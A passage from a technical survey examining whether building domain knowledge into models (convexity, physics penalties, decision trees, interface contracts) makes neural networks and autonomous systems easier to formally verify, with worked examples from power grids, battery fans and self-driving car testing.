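Suppose instead that the battery has two packs of five cells, each with its own fan controller, and that the two fans share a 100-watt supply. Each controller has 10⁵ possible inputs, and any input to one can occur with any input to the other, so there are 10¹⁰ joint cases. But engineers can check each controller separately, which takes 2 × 10⁵ checks. If they prove that neither controller ever draws more than 50 watts, the total cannot exceed 100 watts. The 50-watt limit is an interface contract, a condition that one part guarantees and other parts can rely on.

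A contract leaves out how the parts behave together. If one controller sometimes draws 60 watts, but only while the other draws less than 40, the system is safe even though the contract is false. Engineers then have to find a better contract or check the joint cases. The number of checks also rises when one part depends on a value from the other. If the second controller also received the first fan's power, rounded to ten levels, it would have 10⁶ possible inputs. The total would be 1.1 million checks, still about 9,000 times fewer than 10¹⁰.

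Explicit knowledge helps engineers decide where to divide a system and what the values at the boundary mean. A network trained end to end also passes numbers between layers, but nobody has stated what range a particular number must stay in. Even so, naming the boundary isn't always enough. "The camera module reports every pedestrian" would be a useful contract, but perception tasks like this lack the specification that a proof needs.

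### Convexity

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A search for the lowest point can keep going downhill without getting stuck in a smaller dip. Developers can guarantee that a neural network is convex in its inputs by forbidding negative weights between hidden layers, while weights that come directly from the inputs can have either sign. This is called an input-convex neural network.

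If the fan controller is convex, solvers can quickly find its lowest power over any box of temperatures, because this is a convex problem. Its highest power is harder to find, because the maximum of a convex function over a box lies at one of the corners, and it could be any of them. Ten inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, which is manageable. The largest power grid networks in the 2026 verification competition have 402 inputs, which would give about 10¹²¹ corners.

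Engineers can sometimes phrase a requirement so that it falls on the easy side. Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, did this for a grid operator who needs to know whether a planned pattern of generation and demand would remain safe if any two lines failed. In their simplified, linear model of power flow, a pattern x is safe if it satisfies a long list of limits aⱼ · x ≤ bⱼ. Their network labels x safe when its output f(x) is at most zero. To rule out missed hazards, they solve one problem for each limit:

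maximise aⱼ · x over all x with f(x) ≤ 0, and check that the result is at most bⱼ.

Because f is convex, the patterns that the network labels safe form a convex region, and maximising a linear function over such a region is a convex problem. A test grid with 39 buses had 3,613 limits, so solving 3,613 convex problems proves that the network never labels an unsafe pattern safe.

A network that fails this check can be repaired by shrinking its "safe" region until it fits inside the true one. But when a region has many dimensions, shrinking it even slightly removes most of its volume. The test grid had 26 inputs, so dividing every length by 1.1 would cut the volume by a factor of about 12, and the network would flag many more safe patterns as dangerous. Christianson and colleagues therefore repeated the shrinking step throughout training, which let the network adapt to it. Their networks made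 screening 10 to 20 times faster, with no missed hazards and a false alarm rate of 2 to 5 percent.

The false alarm rate is measured rather than guaranteed. Proving that the network never flags a safe pattern would require maximising f over the true safe region, which is again the hard direction. The proof that the network misses no hazards also holds only for the linear model, and the test excluded failures that split the grid into separate parts.

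Another common requirement limits how sensitive a network is, meaning how much its output can change when its inputs change slightly. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, studied one of the simplest convex networks:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁ · x) + ReLU(a₂ · x) + … + ReLU(aₙ · x).

Each unit that is on adds its vector aᵣ to the slope. Finding the steepest slope therefore means choosing the subset of vectors with the longest sum, and with n units there are 2ⁿ subsets. Deciding whether this length reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. The problem is easier with few inputs, because known exact methods take time proportional to about nᵈ⁻¹ for d inputs. But even with ten inputs, doubling the number of units multiplies the time by about 500. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no exact method can avoid an exponent that grows with the number of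 inputs.

The difficulty depends on how engineers measure the change in the inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that for convex networks the problem takes only polynomial time if engineers add up the absolute changes in all inputs. For the fan, they can then calculate how much the power can change if one cell warms by a degree. If every cell can change by up to a degree at once, the time grows exponentially with the number of cells but remains manageable for ten. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana studied the hard version, which uses ordinary straight-line distance.

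Froese and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a finished network is convex is hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, even if they have few inputs. With one hidden layer, it takes polynomial time. Developers who encourage but don't guarantee convexity during training may therefore have to solve a hard problem before they can use any of the easier methods.

### Prior evidence and the number of tests

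Knowledge can also reduce the amount of testing needed without a proof that covers every input. Kalra and Paddock's calculation of 275 million failure-free miles doesn't include any information about how engineers built the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) takes the design into account through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely have evidence for that much detail, and when the data contain few or no failures, the details they invent can determine the result.

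The conservative method asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets its design goal, a fatality rate of at most ε per mile. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. When there have been no failures, this worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is at most p is therefore at least

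θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the goal be 100 times safer. An assessor with 90 percent prior confidence starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95 percent. The test drive must therefore multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1:

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the classical calculation. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

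If the prior is wrong, using it to shorten the test is unsafe. If an assessor claims 90 percent prior confidence but the evidence justifies only 10 percent, the guaranteed confidence after 69 million miles without a death is 19 percent instead of 95. A car as dangerous as a human driver would complete 69 million miles without a death 47 percent of the time, but 275 million miles only 5 percent of the time. Even a car twice as dangerous would pass the shorter test 22 percent of the time.

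The justification for the prior therefore needs as much scrutiny as the road test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests justifying the prior by how often similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of safety faults. The suggestion is meant for cars with a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A physics penalty could support a prior too, but assessors would need to know how often networks trained that way had met their safety goals.

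A strong prior can quickly lose its benefit after a failure or a redesign. Under the conservative method, an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that a car meets its design goal needs 3.9 billion miles of driving to claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The conservative method is stricter here because a car that met its goal might be so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is lower than the design goal, because the stated prior gives no reason to believe it is.

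Zhao and colleagues also calculated what happens when developers replace a car's software after 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. With 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million, and with 80 percent about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong evidence about the old design and only a comparison for the new one.

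Caution in one part of the calculation doesn't guarantee a cautious result. A prior that is the worst case for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, can be too optimistic for another, such as confidence in a limit. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed similarly that assessors who try to use incomplete records conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Such a record might show that a safety monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions, without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers.

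### Training on intermediate concepts

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) used statistical arguments to compare a single network that turns camera and radar signals directly into driving commands with a system decomposed into modules for tasks such as detecting vehicles and lanes. They claimed that the single network can need exponentially more training examples. But most of their argument concerns how many examples it takes to show that a finished system is safe enough.

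Suppose an accident requires three errors at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and that earlier errors raise the probability of the next by at most 10 percent. The probability of an accident is then at most

(1.1 × 10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

By their formula, about 16 million examples without any of the errors are enough to establish all three one-in-a-million rates with 95 percent confidence. Testing the complete system directly would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ examples without a failure.

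This saving comes from assuming that the errors are nearly independent, the same assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised in redundant software. If a radar misses 1 percent of the vehicles that a camera misses, both fail together once in 10⁸ examples instead of once in 10¹². To measure that 1 percent, testers would need many camera misses, each of which takes a million examples on average to find. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that accidents almost never happen while every module works properly, giving a sudden tyre explosion as an exception. But accidents that happen while every module works also include those caused by hazards that the designers forgot to assign to a module.

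More recent theory supports a weaker claim about training. It concerns models that reach an answer by applying the same learned rule T times. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports that if the training data include every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T, provided the set of candidate rules has limited complexity. If the data include only the final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to T. For a chain of 1,000 steps, intermediate labels could therefore reduce the number of examples by a factor of around 1,000, which is large but not exponential. Intermediate labels can also make learning harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which every candidate rule leads to the same final answers after two steps. Learning the rule can then require arbitrarily many examples, even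 though learning the answers requires none.

The number of examples needed to train a model, known as sample complexity, differs from the amount of computation needed to verify it. Training examples support a claim about how often the model fails on similar inputs, whereas a proof has to cover every permitted input, and the computation it requires depends on the finished model. One quantity can be high while the other is low. The networks that Katz and colleagues derived from logical formulas need no training data, since the formula determines every weight, yet verifying such networks is NP-complete. A decision tree with a million leaves may need millions of training examples, but a computer can check it in seconds.

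### Results against the hypothesis

How developers build a model makes no difference in ordinary black-box testing. If the model passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate depends only on the number of tests, so it is the same for an informed model and a purely learned one.

A training penalty also leaves the size and form of the network unchanged, so the theorems about worst-case difficulty still apply. The penalty does change the weights, which could speed up a verifier by leaving fewer unstable units to split or slow it down by leaving more, and no theorem here predicts which is more likely.

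Models that people can read are not necessarily easy to check either. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "is cell 3 above 40 °C?", and gives the answer at the leaf where the tests end. The inputs that reach each leaf form a box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, find the smallest change to an input that would alter the tree's answer. They calculate the distance from the input to the box of each leaf with a different answer and take the shortest. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

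Most practical systems add up the outputs of many trees, and checking such an ensemble is NP-complete. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves this by turning each clause of a 3SAT formula into a small tree. For a formula with 100 clauses, each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −100 if it is false. The sum is 100 if every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise. A fast way to decide whether the ensemble ever gives a positive output would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. Each tree in this construction tests only three variables, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining the trees.

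Chen and colleagues worked out how the difficulty grows. For K trees with n leaves each and d input features, exact checking takes time proportional to at most the smaller of

nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ.

With 200 trees of 100 leaves each, the first expression is 10⁴⁰⁰. With two features, the second is 1.6 billion, which is feasible. For larger problems, they developed a method that calculates a guaranteed safe distance, which may be smaller than the true one. On an ensemble of 200 trees that recognises handwritten digits, this method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for an earlier exact method.

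Developers can avoid the hardness by restricting how the trees fit together. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes ensembles in which the thresholds in different trees are far enough apart that a small change to one feature can affect at most one tree, so checking takes close to linear time. The benefit depends on the exact requirement. For boosted ensembles, which add up numerical scores, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that the problem is NP-hard again if the total change across all features is limited, because an attacker can choose which trees to target within that limit.

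The spacing of thresholds is a property of the model, not knowledge about batteries, roads or anything else outside it. Building domain knowledge into an ensemble is neither necessary nor sufficient for that spacing. Informed models may likewise be easier to verify partly because of their simple form, which developers could have imposed without any domain knowledge.

Knowledge written as logical rules must itself be checked, because the rules may conflict. One rule might require a drone to land when its battery is low, and another might forbid landing on water. They conflict only when the battery runs low over water, which is easy to overlook among hundreds of rules. Any statement follows logically from a contradiction, so conflicting rules can be used to "prove" that the drone is safe even if it isn't.

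If the rules combine yes/no statements with "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether any action satisfies all of them in a given situation is NP-complete. Deciding whether such an action exists in every situation is generally harder. A computer can check simpler rules, such as "if A and B, then C" or "A and B never occur together", much more easily, in time proportional to their total length. But if rules can describe relations among an unlimited number of objects, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they are consistent. Adding a neural network and probabilities makes the combined system even harder to verify.

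### Which arguments apply to soft constraints

Monotonicity, symmetry, convexity and interface contracts reduce the checking needed only if they hold throughout the operating domain. A suitable hard constraint ensures this. With a soft constraint, engineers have to prove the property before they can use it.

| Property | Possible hard constraint | What engineers must prove after a soft constraint |
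|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | No negative weights | No increase in an input ever lowers the output |
| Symmetry of ten inputs | Sort the inputs first | Nine swaps of neighbouring inputs never change the output |
| Convexity | No negative weights between hidden layers | The network is convex, which is hard to decide with two or more hidden layers |
| Interface contract | Cap the value one part passes to another | The value stays within its range for every input to that part |

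A proof that the property nearly holds can also be useful. Suppose engineers can prove that warming one cell never lowers the fan's power by more than 0.01 watts per degree. If each of the ten cells has a range of 40 degrees, the power anywhere in the domain can exceed the power at the hottest point by at most

10 × 40 × 0.01 = 4 watts.

A reading of 45 watts at the hottest point would then still prove that the 50-watt limit holds. But this requires a worst-case guarantee for the finished network, which a small average penalty during training doesn't provide.

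Conservative Bayesian inference can use a soft constraint without such a proof, since a prior can rest on a good track record. That can reduce the number of tests, but it only gives a level of confidence about how often the system fails. It doesn't show that the fan will stay below 50 watts for every combination of temperatures.

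## Experiments with knowledge added to the training objective

No theorem shows whether a training penalty makes a neural network easier to verify, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The closest direct comparison is a power-grid study, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) trained networks with and without a penalty for breaking known equations, then calculated the worst mistake each network could make.

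### The task and the penalty

DC optimal power flow simplifies the AC problem by treating voltage magnitudes as constant, which makes the flow on every line a linear function of generation and demand. It has no voltage limits, but it keeps the power balance and the limits on generators and lines. The neural network again predicts the cheapest generator outputs from the demand at every load.

A plan for the generators is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These attach a price to each limit, which is the amount the operator would save if the limit were one megawatt looser. Suppose a cheap generator can produce up to 100 megawatts at €20 per megawatt-hour, an expensive one charges €50, and demand is 150 megawatts. The best plan runs the cheap generator at 100 megawatts and the expensive one at 50. Another megawatt of cheap capacity would save €30 an hour,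 so the price of that limit is 30. One of the KKT conditions requires the price times the unused capacity to be zero:

30 × (100 − 100) = 0.

If a network outputs 90 and 60 megawatts instead, and predicts the same price, the product is 30 × 10 = 300. Neither generator exceeds its limit, but the plan still incurs a penalty because it costs more than necessary.

Such a penalty can be calculated without the correct plan, so Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis could train on 50,000 random demand patterns that nobody had solved, as well as the solved examples. A second network, used only during training, predicted the prices. The network that predicts generator outputs had three hidden layers of 20 units with or without the penalty, so size can't explain any difference between the finished models.

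They also trained three networks with a much simpler penalty, which covered only the generators' own limits. Depending on the network, the penalty grew linearly, quadratically or exponentially with the size of the violation.

### Finding the true worst case

The method for finding the worst case came from Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*. It turns the trained network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with weighted sum s and output z, the constraints are

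z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ s + M(1 − y), z ≤ My,

where M is a large constant and y is either 0 or 1. If y = 1, the constraints force z to equal s, so the unit is on. If y = 0, they force z to be 0. A network with 60 units needs 60 of these switches.

The solver then searches for the largest violation over all demand patterns in which each load lies between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. It tracks the largest violation found so far and an upper bound on all violations, and when the two are equal, that value is the exact maximum.

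Testing on samples is a poor substitute for calculating the worst case. Venzke and colleagues trained plain networks for seven grids and calculated their worst-case violations. These were on average 6.7 times larger than the largest violations in all 100,000 training and test cases, and 32.7 times larger for the lines of one grid.

However, one of their shortcuts weakens the guarantee. They fixed the switch of every unit that was always on or always off in the data, which on average was more than half of the units. The search therefore excludes any demand pattern that would flip one of these units, and such a pattern could cause a worse violation. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis adopted the formulation but don't mention whether they also used the shortcut.

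### What the penalty changed

The table compares the plain networks with two of the informed ones. Each figure is the worst case over the whole range of demand.

| Grid | Penalty in training | Generator limit violation (MW) | Line limit violation (MW) | Extra cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | None | 365 | 146 | 10 |
| 39 buses | Generator limits, exponential | 144 | 87 | 11 |
| 39 buses | All KKT conditions | 133 | 54 | 9 |
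| 118 buses | None | 572 | 252 | 13 |
| 118 buses | Generator limits, exponential | 177 | 114 | 17 |
| 118 buses | All KKT conditions | 209 | 95 | 7 |
| 162 buses | None | 1,725 | 1,224 | 58 |
| 162 buses | Generator limits, exponential | 672 | 657 | 65 |
| 162 buses | All KKT conditions | 696 | 475 | 69 |

The full KKT penalty cut the worst generator violation by 60 to 64 percent, but the networks were still far from safe. On the largest grid, a violation of 696 megawatts is about 10 percent of the maximum total load.

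Most of the benefit for generators didn't require the full set of equations. On the two larger grids, the exponential penalty on generator limits did slightly better than the KKT penalty, and it needs only each generator's minimum and maximum output. The KKT conditions helped more with line limits, which the simpler penalty leaves out. Penalising only generator violations still reduced the worst line violation, by 40 to 55 percent with the exponential version. This result is more informative than the one for generators because those networks hadn't been trained to respect line limits.

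The improvements required almost three times as much training time, and the penalty's weights needed tuning. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several settings and reported the ones with the lowest worst-case generator violation, which favours the informed networks on that measure. They give no results for repeated training runs, so the table doesn't show how much of a small difference is due to chance. A plain network trained for three times as long on more solved examples would have been a useful control.

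In Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis's table, the worst-case extra cost on the 162-bus grid rose from 58 to 69 percent, although they write that it improved on all three grids. The largest distance between a predicted and an optimal generator setting did improve on all three. On the 118-bus grid, the mean error rose from 0.68 to 1.24 percent, so the two networks there weren't equally accurate. For the informed network on that grid, they list an average extra cost of 8.28 percent but a worst case of 7 percent. At least one of these figures must be wrong or use a different scale.

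### Whether the proofs became cheaper

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used an exact solver, which doesn't overestimate, so the lower figures mean that the physics-informed networks behave better in the worst case. The paper gives no solver times, so it doesn't establish whether these networks are also faster or easier to verify.

Venzke and colleagues do report times, for plain networks with 50 units in each of three layers. On average, it took 3.4 minutes to narrow the range of each unit and 1.4 minutes to find the worst violations. Calculating the worst extra cost and the largest distance from the optimum was harder, because the solver also has to represent the optimal plan. This took 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid and didn't finish within three hours on the 162-bus grid. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis give the worst extra cost and largest distance for 162 buses, for both plain and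 informed networks. Their use of smaller networks is therefore a likelier explanation than the physics for why they could calculate these values.

Venzke and colleagues also found a way to reduce worst-case violations without adding physics to the training. The worst cases occurred at the edges of the demand range. When the researchers checked the same networks only for loads between 68 and 92 percent of the maximum, every worst case on three grids fell below a fifth of its original value. Engineers could therefore train a network on a wider range than it will face in operation. This may reduce violations as much as a physics penalty does, but nobody has compared the two directly.

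### The full AC problem

The nonlinear AC equations make exact verification much harder. In an earlier study cited in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022), a solver couldn't find the worst line violation on a 39-bus grid within five hours. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis replaced the exact problem with a simpler one whose answer is always at least as large as the true worst case, then repeatedly added constraints to lower that answer.

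Their networks predict power injections, voltages and currents from the voltages at all buses. Bounding the error of one predicted power injection took about 12 seconds on a 14-bus grid and about 40 minutes on a 200-bus grid. On the 200-bus grid, the study's verifier produced bounds for active power that were on average 949 times tighter than a general-purpose solver's in the same time, although the general-purpose solver did better on some smaller problems. The choice of verifier mattered far more on this grid than the KKT penalty did in the DC experiment. The study can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because all its networks learned corrections to a linear approximation of the physics.

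Giraud and colleagues went further by including the verifier in training. Bound propagation calculates a guaranteed upper bound on each violation, which training can reduce just as it reduces ordinary errors. For the network that predicts voltages, they trained for 50 rounds with only the usual penalties, then added the bounds on voltage and line-current violations, and after 300 rounds added those on generator-output violations. This order helps because narrower ranges for voltage and current give narrower ranges for power, which is the product of the two.

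They trained networks with and without this extra term for grids of 57 to 793 buses, then used α,β-CROWN to prove a limit on each type of violation. The tool only checks whether a violation can exceed a given threshold, so they repeatedly halved the interval of possible thresholds until it was narrow enough or time ran out. The results for the 793-bus grid are below, in "per unit" (multiples of a reference value such as the grid's nominal voltage).

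| Quantity | Network predicts | Worst in 5,000 tests, without → with the term | Proven limit, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | Generator settings | 0.00 → 0.00 | 38.86 → 4.11 |
| Generator active power | All voltages | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 |
| Bus voltage | All voltages | 0.01 → 0.05 | 53 → 0.35 |
| Line flow | All voltages | 0.09 → 0.08 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

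No grid has voltages 53 times their nominal value, so the high limits mostly reflect how much the verifier overestimated before its time ran out. The voltage network's true worst generator violation is between 0.75 and 3,820 without the new term, and between 0.76 and 4.66 with it. Since the violations found in tests hardly changed, the training probably reduced the overestimate more than the actual violations. Verification still became easier in the strict sense, because the same tool proves a much tighter guarantee within the same time limit.

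This result can't be attributed to physics, because every network in the experiment, including those trained without the new term, already had penalties for breaking operating limits. Giraud and colleagues trained no network without these penalties, so they couldn't measure how much the penalties contributed. With the penalties alone, the guarantees were useless on large grids.

Before verification-aware training, the voltage network had a proven limit on generator power about 100 times looser than that of the network that predicts generator settings, although it included more of the physics. The verifier passes its bounds through the circuit equations, some of which amplify errors. On a line with very low reactance, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50 per unit. Even when Giraud and colleagues shrank the range of demand to almost nothing, the proven limits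 for the voltage networks remained high, while those for the other networks mostly fell close to zero. The voltage networks do have the advantage that engineers can verify line flows for them.

Verification-aware training lengthened training of the largest voltage network from 20 to 28 hours. The network also matched demand less well at individual buses, where its active-power score fell from 89.5 to 84.9 percent, but it came slightly closer to the minimum cost. Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 per unit may still be too high for the voltage limit. The voltage guarantee matters more because operators can cap a generator's setting but can't cap a bus voltage in the same way.

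### Networks that solve differential equations

Most physics-informed neural networks solve differential equations. They take a time and a position, and output a quantity u such as temperature or flow speed. For Burgers' equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics, training pushes the following expression towards zero:

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x².

This expression is called the residual. It is zero everywhere for an exact solution, and training evaluates it at a finite set of points.

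These networks are attractive because they are fast. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an equation used to model how contaminants spread through groundwater. A conventional solver takes about a minute for a case that a trained network handles in 2.7 milliseconds.

Training can fail, however, even when the equation is simple. Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Possible Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied equations for processes such as convection, in which a flow carries a pattern along. Their networks learned the slow cases but failed on faster ones. The networks were large enough to represent the correct solution, but the physics penalty made it very hard to find during training. Two remedies reduced errors by up to a factor of 10 to 100. One starts with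 an easy version of the equation and gradually makes it harder, and the other predicts a short stretch of time before moving on to the next. These remedies make failure less likely, but a developer still has to check whether a particular network has failed.

Sampling the residual isn't a reliable way to find its maximum. Eiras and colleagues examined a published network for the groundwater equation. The largest residual they found was 0.0011 with 10,000 random samples, but 21.09 with a million, about 19,000 times larger.

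### Bounding the residual everywhere

Proving that the residual is small everywhere requires more than ordinary network verification, because the residual contains the network's derivatives. Eiras and colleagues developed ∂-CROWN for this. By the chain rule, a network's derivative is a product of its weights and the slopes of its activation functions, layer by layer. The method first bounds the input of each unit, then encloses the possible slopes between straight lines, and combines these into bounds on the first and second derivatives. The computing time for each derivative bound grows linearly with the number of layers, whereas in the earlier general approach it grows with the square of that number.

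A complete check tests whether the network approximately matches the known starting state, satisfies the conditions at the edges of the region, and keeps its residual below a tolerance everywhere inside the region. Eiras and colleagues applied the method to four equations, including Burgers' equation and the groundwater equation.

Physics-informed training therefore gives engineers another verification problem. But the equation also gives them a specification they can check the network against without knowing the right answers, which many learned systems lack. Engineers could apply the same check to a smooth network fitted only to simulation data, so the knowledge is useful for checking whether or not developers used it in training.

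### From a small residual to a small error

A small residual at the training points doesn't guarantee a small error in the predicted temperature or speed, which is what engineers usually care about. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the equation f(x) = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. A function can be zero at every training point but rise almost immediately to 1 between them, so that its training error is zero even though it is wrong nearly everywhere. Adding training points doesn't help if the function becomes correspondingly steeper.

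They prove that limiting the steepness closes this loophole. If training also penalises slopes above a fixed maximum, and the equation has a unique solution, the network converges to that solution as the number of training points grows and the training error goes to zero. This result holds only in the limit, so for a particular finished network, engineers still need a proven bound on the residual and a way to convert it into a bound on the error.

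The conversion depends on the equation. Consider a battery cell whose temperature above that of the surrounding air is u. If the cell is cooling, a simple model is u′ = −u. Suppose a network starts from the correct temperature and has a residual of at most ε at all times. Its error e then satisfies e′ = −e + r, where r is the residual, so

|e(t)| ≤ ε(1 − e⁻ᵗ),

with e in the exponential denoting Euler's number. The error never exceeds ε. If the cell is overheating, so that a higher temperature makes it heat up faster, the model might be u′ = u. The bound becomes

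|e(t)| ≤ ε(eᵗ − 1).

With ε = 0.001, the error for the overheating cell is at most 0.0017 degrees at time 1 but could reach 22 degrees at time 10. The verified residual is therefore almost no help in judging long predictions for that cell, although it is strong evidence that predictions for the cooling cell are accurate.

Researchers have begun to calculate such bounds for more realistic equations. Mukherjee and colleagues combined formal verification of the residual with explicit error formulas, and the true error stayed below the guaranteed limit in their experiments. In *Learn and Verify* (2026), Tanaka and Yatabe used interval arithmetic, which tracks a guaranteed range for every number in a calculation and accounts for rounding errors. They computed bounds that contain the true solutions of several ordinary differential equations, including one whose solution becomes infinite in finite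 time. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) contrasts these bounds with theoretical results that show an accurate network exists but do not guarantee that training has found it.

Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, calculate error intervals at individual points for networks defined on a mesh, and test them on a large three-dimensional elasticity problem. For a class of linear problems, the computed error recovers the conventional finite element solution exactly. A check this thorough therefore gives the same answer as the conventional solver, so it is unclear how much time the network saves once checking time is included.

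### Lyapunov functions

An accurate solution isn't always necessary. To prove that a drone returns to a steady hover after a gust, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the steady state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every path the drone can follow. It works like a measure of remaining energy, and if it keeps falling, the drone has to settle. If the state x changes at rate g(x), the last condition is

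∇V(x) · g(x) < 0 for every x in the region except the steady state.

Developers can obtain a candidate V by training a physics-informed network on the equation ∇V · g = −w, where w is a chosen function that is positive away from the steady state. The residual is r = ∇V · g + w, so ∇V · g = r − w. V therefore decreases wherever r is smaller than w, so r doesn't have to be close to zero and can be arbitrarily negative.

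For example, in a one-variable system with g(x) = −x and w = x², the exact solution is V = 0.5x². If the network learns 0.4x² instead, which is 20 percent too low, its residual is 0.2x². This is less than x² except at the steady state, so the inaccurate network is still a valid proof of stability.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) proves general versions of this result, including for control Lyapunov functions, which show that a suitable controller can stabilise a system. It also uses upper and lower bounds on the residual to bound the error in the network's solution. For the equation that defines optimal control, these error bounds show how far a controller derived from the network can be from the best possible one.

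Liu and co-workers had already trained physics-informed Lyapunov functions in 2023 and 2025. Mukherjee and colleagues describe how researchers check such functions with solvers that search for a state violating the required inequalities. If the solver proves that no such state exists in the region, the function satisfies the inequalities there, however it was trained. The check needs the equations of motion, even if the training did not use them.

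## Experiments with knowledge built into the model's structure

Developers can give the model a form that is easier to check instead of penalising mistakes during training. Such forms include a decision tree, a short program, and a network whose last layer corrects its output. Proofs about these models can take seconds, but many cover only a few steps of operation or a single rule.

### Decision trees extracted from networks

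A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state of a system. In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. Decision trees are hard to train this way, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then fit a tree to its decisions.

VIPER starts by letting the network control the system and recording which action it takes in each state. It fits a decision tree to these records and lets the tree take over. The tree makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided, so VIPER looks up what the network would do there, adds those answers to the records and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. When a pole balances on a cart, for example, the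 next push matters much more if the pole is about to fall than if it is upright. This weighting keeps the trees small. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while the same approach without the weighting needed 7,967.

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs can move from a given state before the tree changes its action. This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. Doing the same for a neural network with Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Checking the tree was therefore at least 4 times faster, and more than 1,200 times faster for the state that timed out. It also gave more precise answers.

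However, Bastani and colleagues trained this network separately on the tree's seven inputs, such as the ball's position and velocity, because the network that the tree imitates plays from images. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, also object that the programs for verifying trees and networks are too different for their running times to be comparable. Network verifiers have improved a lot since 2018. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the current leading tool as much more scalable than earlier solver-based methods. The gap that Bastani and colleagues measured is probably smaller today.

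Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a 31-node tree extracted from a neural network never loses a simplified version of Pong. The solver found a counterexample in which the paddle moves back and forth near the edge of the screen and misses the ball. The original network did not make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. The tree was simple enough to repair by hand, by adding one node. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the fault. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. They could not tell whether the original network had other faults.

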